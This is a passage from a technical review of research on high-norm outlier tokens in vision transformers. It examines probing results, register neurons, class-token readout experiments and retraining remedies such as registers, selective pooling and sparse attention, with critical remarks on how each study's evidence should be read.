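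It is less certain whether DeiT-III-Small has outliers in the original sense. Baxevanakis and colleagues found a single broad group of norms in it, mostly between 200 and 900, with a tail up to about 1,400. The norms have no gap like the one in DINOv2-Giant, so the number of outliers depends on the chosen norm cutoff. They describe the result more as noise scattered over the map than as distinct artifacts.

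### Hierarchical transformers

Swin and PVT are hierarchical transformers, which merge neighbouring patches, so the grid gets coarser with depth. Swin restricts attention to local windows. PVT shortens the list of keys and values in each layer and uses convolutions, which combine each token with its immediate neighbours.

In Swin-Small, high-norm tokens cluster over meaningful regions of the image instead of appearing as isolated spots in the background. They are more useful than ordinary tokens for reconstructing pixels and slightly more useful for classification, but less useful for predicting position. In PVT-b2, all three results are reversed. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that the architecture determines what each kind of token stores, with appearance concentrated in Swin's high-norm tokens and coarse position in PVT's.

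The perfect score for position in PVT may have a simpler explanation. Its final grid has 49 cells (7 by 7), so the top 2 percent of tokens is about one per image. If the same cell, such as one corner, had the highest norm in nearly every image, a probe could score 100 percent by learning what that cell looks like. Baxevanakis and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily as they narrowed the group from the top 50 percent to the top 2 percent, which fits both explanations. Counting how often each cell falls in the top group would distinguish them.

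The hierarchical models show that a high norm doesn't mean the same thing in every architecture, though they don't contradict the original finding about plain ViTs. Researchers need to rerun the probes on each new architecture before treating its high-norm tokens as stores of global information.

### High norm and high attention

Darcet and colleagues used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably. Baxevanakis and colleagues argue that the terms are equivalent in DINOv2-Giant, where maps of norms and maps of the class token's attention look nearly identical, but not in general. In DINOv2-Large, they found background patches that dominated the attention map, while the map of norms was much cleaner. They call these patches "high-attention tokens" and reserve "outlier" for tokens with a high norm.

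The distinction is useful, but the example may depend on where the norms were measured. It uses attention from the last layer and norms from that layer's output, but the last layer computes attention from the tokens that enter it. Ma and colleagues selected background patches in DINOv2-Large purely by attention, keeping those that received more from the class token in the last layer than any object patch did. One layer earlier, these patches had an average norm of 523, compared with 54 to 57 for other patches. They chose that layer because norms drop sharply in the last one. In this model, then, the high-attention tokens were outliers when the class token attended to them, but a map of the final norms does not show this.

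There may also be a lasting mismatch between attention and norm, because layer normalization leaves a token's norm with little direct effect on the attention it receives. A token with a long key can attract attention even if its own norm is ordinary. In DINOv2-Small, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that most tokens with unusually long keys had ordinary norms at the output.

A background token can also hold global information without a high norm. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch token most similar to the class token lies inside the box around the labelled object. For DINO's ViT, which has no outliers, it did in 45.3 percent of images. A convolutional network trained with the same method reached 71.1 percent, using its average feature in place of a class token. So removing every token above a norm threshold would not guarantee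 that the remaining tokens describe their own patches.

### Whether the stored information is new

Any global information that outliers and registers store might be missing from the class token. Baxevanakis and colleagues tested this for registers in DINOv2 models trained with four of them. They trained a classifier on the class token and the average patch token, then added all four registers to its input. Accuracy on ImageNet went from 82.3 to 82.1 percent for the Small model, from 85.1 to 84.9 for Base and from 86.6 to 86.7 for Large. Baxevanakis and colleagues suggest that the registers' information overlaps with that of the class token.

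This is a fair reading for ImageNet labels, but results differ on other tasks. In *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation*, Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on ImageNet using the class token of DINOv2-Giant together with either the average patch token or the average register. Replacing the patch average with the register average slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 87.1 to 86.6 percent. It raised accuracy from 75.4 to 78.1 percent on photographs that researchers had selected because classifiers get them wrong, and from 62.9 to 64.4 percent on sketches. Some of these gains may come from removing the patch average rather than adding the register average.

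Registers also hold information that has little to do with object classes. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, predicted the average colour of an image from DINOv2 features. Adding the registers to the average patch token raised the share of variance explained (R²) from 0.735 to 0.820. Registers also raised R² from 0.573 to 0.663 for a probe that received every patch token separately, so averaging the patches does not fully explain the gain. Colour does little to distinguish most ImageNet classes, so a classification test would miss this information. These comparisons left out the class token, which may hold the same colour information.

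### Where to draw the line

Every result about outliers depends on the rule used to pick them, and the two common rules fail in different ways. A fixed norm threshold, such as 150, works for only one model. *SinkPruner* (2026), a method for discarding image tokens in multimodal models, notes that DINOv2's norms fall in a very different range from CLIP's, so researchers would have to find a new threshold for each model. It ranks tokens within each model instead, which needs no such adjustment.

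But the top 2 percent of any set of tokens will count as outliers, even if the norms form a single bell curve, where that group begins only about two standard deviations above the mean. This happened with DINOv2-Small in the replication, although Baxevanakis and colleagues knew that the model lacked outliers and used it for contrast.

The problem is more serious when a study treats the top group as real outliers. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) took the 2.37 percent figure from DINOv2-Giant and applied it to layer 8 of DINOv2-Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the selected tokens and found features for texture and background structure, not global content. Switching off the five most active features reduced the similarity of the model's representations to the originals by only 0.31 percent, compared with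 0.65 percent for an autoencoder trained on all of that model's tokens. They propose that outliers serve as a "texture sink".

A simpler explanation is that these were ordinary tokens from the upper end of the norm range, which would account for both the local content and the small effect. The result is therefore weak evidence about the outliers in larger models. DINOv2-Small may still have outliers in its middle layers that disappear before the output, where the other studies measured norms. A plot of the norms at layer 8 would show whether there is a separate high-norm group.

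Such a plot can also reveal more than one group of outliers. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) measured output norms over 10,000 images in SigLIP2-So400, an image encoder trained on captions, and found two clusters of outliers. A procedure that locates and suppresses the neurons behind the outliers removed only one cluster at first and had to run again to find the other. A single cutoff would have merged the clusters or missed one, and any probe trained on the result would have averaged over tokens that may hold different information.

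## Interventions that show how outlier tokens form

Probes can describe what an outlier token contains but not how it formed. Two research groups looked for the cause by editing trained models as they processed images. One group traced the tokens' high norms to a small set of neurons in the MLPs. The other found an earlier step, in which certain background patches attend unusually strongly to the class token. Both papers number layers from 0, so the 24 layers of DINOv2-Large are layers 0 to 23.

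### Register neurons

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues recorded the highest patch norm after every attention step and MLP in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Outliers appeared after the layer 6 MLP, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on single patches right afterwards.

A neuron here is one of the 3,072 intermediate numbers that an MLP computes for each token. If neuron n has activation sₙ and output weights wₙ (a vector of 768 numbers), the MLP adds Σₙ sₙwₙ to the token, plus a constant. One very large activation can therefore greatly increase a token's norm, and each neuron always pushes tokens along the same line. In layer 6, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the patch with the highest norm. Jiang and colleagues mapped the activations of several of these neurons over the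 patch grid, and the maps matched the positions of all the outliers.

They call such neurons register neurons and find them as follows:

1. In each image of a sample, mark the patches whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for OpenCLIP-Base, 150 for DINOv2-Large).
2. For every MLP neuron up to a chosen layer, average the activation over the marked patches, then over the images.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages.

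For OpenCLIP-Base, they searched layers 0 to 5 and kept ten of the 18,432 neurons. They could stop before layer 6 because changing the earlier register neurons also changed the activations in layer 6. In DINOv2-Large, where the outliers appear at the MLP of layer 17, they kept 45 neurons from layers up to 17.

This ranking only shows that the neurons are active where outliers occur. To test whether they cause the outliers, Jiang and colleagues took each register neuron's highest activation across all tokens, copied it to one chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch then developed the high norm and attracted the class token's attention, while the other patches did neither. By choosing several patches at once, they could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart.

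The same edit on randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when the researchers gave those neurons the large activations of the register neurons. So the effect must depend on the neurons' output weights as well as the size of their activations. In the register neurons the researchers plotted, a few of each neuron's 768 output weights were much larger than the rest, often at the same coordinates across neurons.

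*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) applied a similar edit to DINOv2-Base. After layer 8 of the unedited model, the highest patch norm was 57 times the median. Moving the activations of just two neurons to an extra token reduced this ratio to 18.6. Moving those of 50 neurons reduced it to 2.3, close to the 1.7 measured in a version of the model trained with registers.

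### Test-time registers

The same edit can move the outliers off the image altogether. Jiang and colleagues added an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros, and copied the register neurons' activations there instead of to a patch. This test-time register took on the high norm, and the patches no longer had outliers. They then trained linear probes on different tokens of DINOv2-Large (accuracy in percent; CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes):

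| Token | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 85.6 | 93.4 |
| Outlier token | 84.5 | 92.8 |
| Test-time register | 84.5 | 93.0 |
| Trained register | 83.1 | 93.0 |
| Patch at the image centre | 73.3 | 88.1 |

The test-time register matches the outlier tokens it replaces. It has no pixels of its own, so all its information about the image must have come from other tokens through attention. But an extra token without the large activations could also collect information this way, and Jiang and colleagues don't report a probe on such a token. The table therefore doesn't show whether the large activations help a token gather global information.

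The effect on object discovery is clearer. With LOST, the method whose failure first drew attention to outliers, DINOv2-Large found the main object in 32.2 percent of images on VOC 2007. Adding a test-time register raised this to 53.8 percent, close to the 56.2 percent of the version trained with registers. The gains on two other datasets were 21 and 17 points. Linear probe accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3 percent. Outliers on the patch grid therefore explain most of the gap on this task between DINOv2-Large trained with and without registers. OpenCLIP's scores hardly changed, probably because its value vectors already filter out much of the outlier signal.

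Moving outliers also provides causal evidence that an outlier's patch loses influence, which earlier probes had left uncertain. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph of one object if the name of another is written on it. The text misled CLIP on 50.5 percent of about 1,000 such photographs. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches with the text, this fell to 7.5 percent, about the same as when they painted over the text (7.6 percent).

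Layer norm may explain this. If adding a large vector makes a token's norm ten times as large, layer norm shrinks the rest of the token's content to about a tenth of its usual size before the next step. The text would then have little influence, even if a suitable probe could still recover it from the token.

### Whether the model needs the stored content

Setting the register neurons to zero everywhere, without moving their activations, lowered OpenCLIP-Base's accuracy at matching ImageNet photographs to class names from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. This might suggest that the model needs the image information stored in the outliers.

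A further experiment makes that unlikely. Jiang and colleagues kept the neurons at zero and gave every attention head an extra key k′ and value v′, fixed at the test-time register's average key and value over 1,000 images. Each token could then receive v′ in proportion to its attention to k′. Accuracy returned to 71.3 percent, and no high-norm tokens remained in any layer.

A constant can't hold information about a particular image, so the model did not need the stored content for this task. It needed a place to send spare attention and a typical contribution from that place. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with CLIP ViT-Large in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. Setting the two largest activations to zero clearly reduced accuracy, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference.

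Replacing a token with zeros is misleading because it puts the network in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) showed this for trained registers. In DINOv2-Small with registers, zeroing them lowered classification accuracy from 67.3 to 48.4 percent, but accuracy was 67.8 percent when they were replaced with registers from other images. That swap also kept segmentation and the matching of corresponding patches within about one point of normal. These tests used frozen features, so register content could still matter for other tasks or if the model is trained further.

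### Readout from the class token

Jiang and colleagues note that they did not examine how attention layers contribute to outliers. Ma and colleagues did, focusing on what they call class-token readout, in which a patch token attends to the class token and adds part of the class token's content to its own.

On 100 photographs, they followed the artifact patches, which they had picked by the class token's last-layer attention, through DINOv2-Large. Three changes appeared in order:

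1. From layer 13, the artifact patches attended unusually strongly to the class token. The average weight peaked at 0.40 in layer 15.
2. From about layer 17, their norms rose sharply.
3. Around layers 18 to 20, the class token's own attention began to concentrate on them.

In DINOv2-Giant, readout also rose before norms did, from layer 12 compared with about layer 17. The order was the same but less distinct in OpenCLIP-Large, where readout rose at layer 8 and norms around layer 10.

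An earlier event need not be a cause, so Ma and colleagues intervened by limiting the readout. If Aᵢc is the attention weight from patch i to the class token and Ω is the cap, the new weights are

Ãᵢc = min(Aᵢc, Ω)

Ãᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ · (1 − min(Aᵢc, Ω)) / (1 − Aᵢc) for every other token j

The second line redistributes the removed attention among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, so the weights still add up to 1. If a patch gives the class token a weight of 0.40 and the cap is 0.1, every other weight grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The cap applied to all patches in all layers, but not to the class token's own attention. The table shows the results for DINOv2-Large, with norms measured after the second-to-last layer.

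| Cap Ω | Norm: artifact patches | Norm: object patches | Norm: other background | Class token's attention to artifact patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 57 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.3 | 354 | 55 | 53 | 0.247 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 55 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 53 | 50 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 124 | 51 | 49 | 0.115 |

The norm of the artifact patches fell by 76 percent, and each tighter cap reduced it further. The class token's attention to them fell by 60 percent, although the cap didn't act on that attention directly. Ma and colleagues chose the artifact patches before intervening, so an outlier that moved to another patch would be counted in a different column. The averages in those columns fell slightly, so it's unlikely that many outliers moved.

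This is good evidence that readout contributes to the high norms, but readout isn't the whole cause. With the cap at 0, the artifact patches still had 2.5 times the norm of other background patches. That cap blocked the direct route from the class token to the patches in every layer, so nothing from the class token could reach any patch, even indirectly. The remaining excess must have arisen among the patches themselves.

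How much readout matters also varies between models. The last column below shows what share of the artifact patches' excess norm, compared with other background patches, disappears under full blocking.

| Model | Artifact norm, no cap | Artifact norm, blocked | Other background, blocked | Excess removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 523 | 124 | 49 | 84% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 478 | 53 | 50 | 99% |
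| OpenCLIP-Large | 109 | 89 | 24 | 22% |

Readout explains nearly all of the excess in DINOv2-Giant but only about a fifth in OpenCLIP-Large. Ma and colleagues suggest that differences in training may be responsible. They don't report a control that similarly caps attention to some other token, so part of the effect could come from disturbing attention in general.

### Why repeated readout makes patches resemble the class token

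Ma and colleagues also argue mathematically that repeated readout pulls patch tokens towards the class token. Their argument uses the simplified layer from the first section, in which the new vector for patch i is hᵢ + cᵢh_CLS + Σⱼ aᵢⱼhⱼ and the weights cᵢ and aᵢⱼ add to 1. They assume the class token attends only to itself, so each layer turns h_CLS into 2h_CLS. Let eᵢ = hᵢ − h_CLS be the difference between patch i and the class token.

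1. Replace each hⱼ in the sum by h_CLS + eⱼ. Because the weights add up to 1, the new patch vector is hᵢ + h_CLS + Σⱼ aᵢⱼeⱼ.
2. Subtract the new class token, 2h_CLS. The new difference is eᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼeⱼ.
3. Let E be the length of the longest difference before the layer. The weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1 − cᵢ, so no new difference is longer than E + (1 − cᵢ)E. If every patch gives the class token a weight of at least ε, this is at most (2 − ε)E.
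4. The class token has doubled in length. The ratio ρ = E/‖h_CLS‖ therefore becomes at most (2 − ε)/2 = 1 − ε/2 times its previous value.

With ε = 0.1, the relative difference shrinks by at least 5 percent per layer. After 24 layers, it is at most 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29 of its starting value. If ρ was 1 at the start, every patch points within about 17 degrees of the class token.

The argument leaves out the MLPs, layer norm and the learned value maps. It also requires the class token's norm to double in every layer, which would make it almost 17 million times as large after 24 layers. In real models, Marouani and colleagues found that the layer norm before attention makes the class token and the patch tokens less alike, which counteracts the convergence.

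The proposition also applies equally to every patch, so, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it can't explain why only certain patches become outliers or why their norms grow so sharply. It makes the proposed mechanism plausible, but the evidence for the mechanism comes from the capping experiment.

### Masking, value surgery and fine-tuning

If readout damages patch tokens, restricting it should make those tokens more useful for tasks that depend on location. Ma and colleagues tested three ways to restrict it. The simplest, masking, sets the cap to 0 in all layers and leaves the weights unchanged.

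Value surgery adds a correction to the patches' value vectors in a few middle layers:

1. The researchers pass the class tokens of 500 ImageNet images through each head's value map, a matrix whose columns each contribute part of the resulting value vector.
2. They select up to three columns per head that make unusually large contributions across many images, and scale each to length 1. These columns form the matrix D.
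3. They replace each patch's value vector z by z − αD[Dᵀz]₊, where [ ]₊ sets negative numbers to zero.

With a single column and α = 1, the surgery would remove any positive component along that column. But it uses α = 2 for DINOv2-Large, 3.8 for DINOv2-Giant and 7 for OpenCLIP-Large. In OpenCLIP, where it uses one column per head, a component of 1 becomes −6. Because this reverses and enlarges the component, the surgery's benefits can't be attributed simply to removing class-token content.

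The third method, fine-tuning, trains the whole network a little further, penalizing it when a few patches attend to the class token far more than the rest do. This took only 1,000 updates for DINOv2-Large. Surgery and fine-tuning both keep the mask in place.

The first two result columns give the percentage of VOC 2007 images in which TokenCut, another method for finding objects without labels, located an object correctly. The last column gives the average percentage overlap between predicted and true regions when OpenCLIP labels each part of an image by comparing it with class names.

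| Method | DINOv2-Large, objects | DINOv2-Giant, objects | OpenCLIP-Large, regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 60.1 | 52.4 | 33.4 |
| Trained registers | 65.6 | 64.8 | – |
| Test-time register | 64.6 | 62.2 | 35.1 |
| Masking | 61.7 | 62.1 | 40.5 |
| Value surgery | 66.3 | 65.3 | 43.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.7 | – | 45.1 |

Differences of a point or so in the first two columns mean little, because Ma and colleagues chose the best of 26 TokenCut settings separately for each method and dataset. The larger differences suggest that high norms and poor local features are partly separate problems. In OpenCLIP-Large, masking leaves most of the excess norm in place but improves the labelling of regions by 7 points, while a test-time register, which is designed to remove high norms from the patches, improves it by less than 2. In DINOv2-Large, by contrast, masking removes most of the excess norm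 but improves object discovery less than a test-time register does.

The OpenCLIP fine-tuning result is harder to interpret because some of the gain may come from the extra training. The fine-tuning took almost 20,000 updates on captioned images, and Ma and colleagues report no run with the same training but without the penalty.

### How the two accounts fit together

The two accounts are compatible and probably describe an earlier and a later step. In DINOv2-Large, both studies find that norms rise sharply at about layer 17, two layers after readout peaks. An MLP processes each token separately, so its neurons can respond only to what a token already contains. Readout in layers 13 to 15 could supply the content that activates the register neurons. These neurons would then produce the high norm, and the class token would then attend to the high-norm tokens. Shi and colleagues also regard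 high norms as a late symptom, which they attribute to a tendency to represent the whole image through background patches.

Neither study tested the link between the two steps. One could test it directly by capping the readout and recording the register neurons' activations, which should fall if the readout triggers them. The order of the steps is also somewhat uncertain because the 45 register neurons in DINOv2-Large lie in layers 12 to 17. Some of them may be active before or during the readout and may even contribute to it.

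In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) looked for the cause of outlier tokens in the model's weights. In DINOv2-Giant, outliers from different images point in almost the same direction, with an average angle of 5.5 degrees between them. They approximated each layer by a matrix, as if the image had only one token, and multiplied the matrices together. From about layer 20, the direction this product stretches the most was close to the direction of the real outliers. Reducing the largest stretching factors in the model's weights reduced the outliers.

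This fits well with register neurons, whose fixed output weights would push every outlier the same way. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that outliers contain almost no information about the image, but this conflicts with the probe results and doesn't follow from the small angle. The outliers had an average norm of 434, and two vectors with that norm at an angle of 5.5 degrees are still about 42 apart. An ordinary token had a norm of only 58, so the differences between outliers are large enough for a probe to use.

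The single-token approximation predicts the direction of outliers but not which patches become them, because it leaves out all interaction between tokens. The other two accounts don't fully explain this either. Moving register neurons' activations determines where outliers appear, but in an unedited model something else must activate those neurons on particular patches. Readout is one candidate, though it is unclear why some background patches attend so strongly to the class token. In OpenCLIP-Large, most of the excess norm survives without any readout, so the trigger must come mainly from the patches' own content, their positions or the attention between them.

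## Retraining with registers and with other remedies

Editing a trained model can show how its outlier tokens form, but not whether different training would have produced better patch tokens. To test this, researchers train the same model twice, once in the usual way and once with a change, such as extra tokens, a new way to pool the patches or an additional loss. Comparing the two models shows which defects of a spatial map the change removes and which remain, but it reveals little about mechanisms because every weight can differ between them.

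### Training with registers

Darcet and colleagues add registers to the sequence right after the patch embedding. Like the class token, each register starts from a learned value that is the same for every image and takes part in attention in every layer. The model discards the registers at the output, so their contents are not part of the patch grid. No loss applies to them directly, and they can affect the result only when other tokens attend to them. The idea came from the Memory Transformer, a translation model from 2020. Four registers add less than 2 percent to the computation.

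Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT-III-Base, OpenCLIP-Base and DINOv2-Large with and without four registers. With registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three models. Each table cell gives the result without registers, then with them. The first three columns show results from linear probes on frozen features: ImageNet accuracy, overlap between predicted and true regions on ADE20k (a set of labelled scenes), and depth error on indoor photographs. The last column gives the percentage of VOC 2007 images in which LOST found an object.

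| Model | ImageNet | ADE20k | Depth error | LOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Probe results changed little, while object discovery improved by 15 to 20 points in two of the models. Only about 2 percent of patches are outliers, so they probably cause few extra errors in a trained probe. LOST has no training step and compares the tokens of an image with one another, so a few abnormal vectors can distort the whole comparison.

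With OpenCLIP, adding registers lowered LOST's scores on all three datasets. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on this model's value vectors, which show no artifacts even without registers, so there was little for registers to fix. With DINOv2, LOST still found fewer objects after registers were added than it did with the original DINO, at 55.4 compared with 61.9 percent.

They also trained DINOv2-Large with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps and produced most of the gain in segmentation and depth estimation. ImageNet accuracy kept improving with more registers, which suggests that this gain does not come from removing artifacts.

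Baxevanakis and colleagues' comparison of the published DINOv2 models supports the same conclusion. Registers raised ImageNet accuracy from 81.2 to 81.7 percent in the Small model, which has no outliers to remove, and from 86.9 to 87.3 percent in the Giant model. But the smaller DINOv2 models learned by imitating the Giant one, so their gains may come partly from the Giant model's gain.

### What happens to the other patch tokens

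Probes by Darcet and colleagues suggest that a register takes over the role of the outlier tokens but doesn't improve the other patch tokens by drawing global information out of them. On the aircraft dataset, a probe on an outlier token of DINOv2 identified the aircraft type in 73.3 percent of images, and a probe on the register that replaced the outliers did so in 71.1 percent. With an ordinary patch token, accuracy was 15.5 percent in the model without registers and 14.5 percent in the model with one. Probes of ordinary tokens for local information also gave nearly the same results in both models. Adding the register changed position accuracy from 66.3 to 65.8 percent and pixel error from 15.9 to 16.0.

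This matters because ordinary tokens also hold information from elsewhere in the image. If removing outliers doesn't change these tokens, it should do little for tasks that depend on all patches. Siméoni and colleagues tested this while developing DINOv3, using models with 7 billion parameters trained for 150,000 iterations:

| Test | No treatment | Four registers | Attention bias | Value gating |
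|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.4 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| ADE20k overlap | 53.2 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 52.2 |

Attention bias gives the attention layers one extra learned key and value, much like the constant pair that can replace a test-time register. Value gating adds a learned constant vector to the output of attention. Registers removed the outliers most cleanly, attention bias left some, and value gating removed the clear outliers but raised norms overall. None of the three improved segmentation, but the runs were short, and the damage from outliers might grow with longer training.

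### Patch Score and Point-in-Box

High norms are therefore an incomplete measure of what is wrong with patch tokens. The comparison that Shi and colleagues applied to DINO ignores norms altogether. It rests on the Patch Score, the cosine similarity between the final token of patch i and the final class token:

Sᵢ = hᵢ · h_CLS / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖h_CLS‖)

Point-in-Box is the percentage of images in which the patch with the highest Patch Score lies inside the box around the labelled object. Shi and colleagues computed it on ImageNet validation images with a single annotated object.

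| Training | Convolutional network | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |

Registers removed the high norms in both ViTs, but Point-in-Box got slightly worse. The patch most similar to the class token usually lies in the background, whether or not the model has outliers. This fits the finding that registers leave ordinary patch tokens unchanged.

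The absolute numbers are harder to interpret, because a score of about 42 percent could be close to chance. A patch picked at random would score the average share of the image that the boxes cover, and objects in ImageNet photographs often fill much of the frame. Shi and colleagues found that Point-in-Box stayed between 0.42 and 0.44 while a ViT-B/16 learned to classify, and they conclude that object information spreads into the background from the start of training. But if an untrained network scores about the same, the flat curve shows only that training never tied the class token to the object's patches.

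A high Point-in-Box score doesn't guarantee useful patch tokens either. Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, measured the score in every layer of a small DINO model. Early layers scored higher than late ones, but their tokens were considerably worse for segmentation. An early token may represent its own patch well but contain too little information about what the object is.

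### Whether the background is a shortcut

Shi and colleagues call the underlying behaviour lazy aggregation, meaning that the model uses irrelevant background patches "as shortcuts to represent global semantics". They attribute it partly to labels that describe the whole image, so training doesn't determine which patch should hold the information. They also point to attention, which can move information to any patch, including the many background patches in most photographs.

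This use of "shortcut" is easy to misread. A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being part of what the label means, such as grass in photographs of cows. A classifier that relied on grass would do worse if the grass were removed. Shi and colleagues ran this kind of removal test on a ViT-B/16 trained with labels. They ranked each image's patches by Patch Score, masked some of them in the input and classified the image again.

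Masking the patches with the highest scores, which were mostly background, did not reduce accuracy even when more than half of the image was masked. It sometimes raised accuracy slightly, by 1.2 percent for this model. Masking the patches with the lowest scores reduced accuracy by up to 60 percent.

The model relies mainly on the object's pixels, although the tokens most similar to the class token lie elsewhere. It stores information from the object in background tokens. This can fairly be called a shortcut in how the model learns to arrange information, but the experiment is evidence against a shortcut feature in the background. Someone who read a map of Patch Scores as a map of evidence would wrongly conclude that the model relies on the background.

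This test can't show whether the classification depends on information stored in the masked patches' tokens, because masking a patch in the image removes its pixels but not its token, which the model can still use for storage. Testing that would require ablating the tokens inside the network. An average over ImageNet could also hide a few classes for which the model relies on the background.

### Less background and shorter attention

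Shi and colleagues also tested their two proposed conditions by retraining. To reduce the share of background tokens, they trained a ViT-Base with patches of 28 by 28 pixels instead of 16 by 16, because larger patches absorb small areas of background. The share fell by about 10 percent. Point-in-Box rose from 0.44 to 0.52, but accuracy fell from 62 to 55 percent. This is weak evidence for the role of background tokens in particular, because the larger patches also cut the total number of tokens from 196 to 64 at 224 by 224 pixels.

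The test of attention is more direct. In a ViT-Small, they replaced global attention with attention inside small windows:

| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 50.1 |
| Four of 12 | 71.7 | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9 | 59.8 |

The class token's closest match lies on the object more often when attention is more restricted, which supports the idea that global attention spreads object information into the background. However, restricting attention to windows in every layer lowers accuracy by more than eight points, so long-range attention is evidently also useful. Even with this restriction, the object-match score stays below the convolutional network's 68.4 percent.

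### Selective pooling

Shi and colleagues' own remedy, LaSt-ViT, keeps global attention and changes how the model forms its summary of the image. If xᵢⱼ is coordinate j of the final token of patch i, the method works as follows:

1. It treats the coordinates of each patch token as a signal, removes the high frequencies with a Fourier transform and obtains smoothed values x̂ᵢⱼ.
2. It gives every value a stability score, x̂ᵢⱼ / (|x̂ᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ| + ε), where ε is a small constant. The score is high when the smoothed value is large and close to the original.
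3. For each coordinate, it averages the original values of the K patches with the highest scores. These averages together form the summary vector on which the loss acts.

The assumption is that an object's tokens vary less from one coordinate to the next than the background's do. This is odd because a token's coordinates have no natural order, although training with the filter in place could create one. A comparison of pooling methods in an OpenCLIP-Base model suggests that selecting patches matters more than the filter. The last column gives the overlap on VOC when the model labels each patch by comparing its token with class names.

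| Pooling during training | ImageNet accuracy | VOC overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| All 196 patches | 55.3 | 13.5 |
| Maximum of each coordinate | 53.1 | 71.9 |
| Selective, K = 98 | 56.2 | 75.9 |

Taking the maximum of each coordinate already gives most of the improvement. Selective pooling puts patch tokens into the same space as the text, which a separate class token need not do, but this alone does not explain why it helps. Plain averaging, shown in the row with all 196 patches, does the same and reaches only 13.5 percent.

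A more likely explanation is that averaging sends the same training signal to every patch, so background tokens also learn to match the caption. With selection, a patch gets no direct signal for a coordinate unless it is chosen for that coordinate.

Shi and colleagues found that LaSt-ViT also removed the high norms. The Point-in-Box score rose from 42.7 to 55.1 percent with label training, from 39.8 to 50.1 with CLIP and from 44.5 to 69.7 with DINO. Some of this rise may come from the method's design, since the summary now consists directly of patch values. Object discovery is a more independent test. With DINO, a simple threshold on the Patch Score found the object in 64.4 percent of VOC 2007 images, compared with 61.9 percent for LOST on the unmodified model.

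### Changing how tokens interact

A further option is to let each token attend to fewer others. Su replaced the softmax in every attention layer with a function called entmax-1.5. For scores zᵢ, the weights are

aᵢ = (max(zᵢ − τ, 0) / 2)²

with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Every token with a score below τ gets a weight of exactly zero. In the earlier example, where one token had a score of 5 and the other 196 had a score of 0, softmax gave the first token a weight of 0.43. Here τ is 3, so the first token gets a weight of 1 and the others get nothing.

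Su trained four versions of DINO's ViT-Small with the same recipe for 200 epochs. One uses Marouani and colleagues' method, which gives class and patch tokens separate weights in some layers. The last three columns show segmentation overlap as a percentage.

| Version | ImageNet | VOC | ADE20k | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.5 | 42.8 | 19.9 | 36.8 |
| Four registers | 70.0 | 44.3 | 19.5 | 36.0 |
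| Separate weights | 70.0 | 46.2 | 20.5 | 36.5 |
| Sparse attention | 70.1 | 48.8 | 22.0 | 37.9 |

DINO models don't develop outliers, so registers had none to replace, and their effect on segmentation was mixed. Sparse attention improved all three segmentation scores. It barely improved depth estimation, where registers did better on two of three datasets. Su didn't try larger models or repeat the runs with other random seeds. Without repeated runs, the smaller differences may be noise.

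Marouani and colleagues tested a larger model, a DINOv2-Large in which attention bias already limited the high norms. Giving the two kinds of token separate normalization layers raised the average overlap on three segmentation datasets from 64.5 to 65.6 percent, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4 to 85.1 percent. Sharing weights between the two kinds of token therefore seems to degrade patch tokens somewhat, even after outliers are treated.

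### Long training and Gram anchoring

Very long training provides the clearest sign that registers don't solve the whole problem. Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3's 7-billion-parameter model with four registers for a million iterations. Accuracy on ImageNet rose throughout, but segmentation performance on VOC declined after about 200,000 iterations and eventually fell below its early level. The norms of the patch tokens stayed stable, but their directions became more similar to that of the class token, and maps of the similarity between one patch and all others became noisy.

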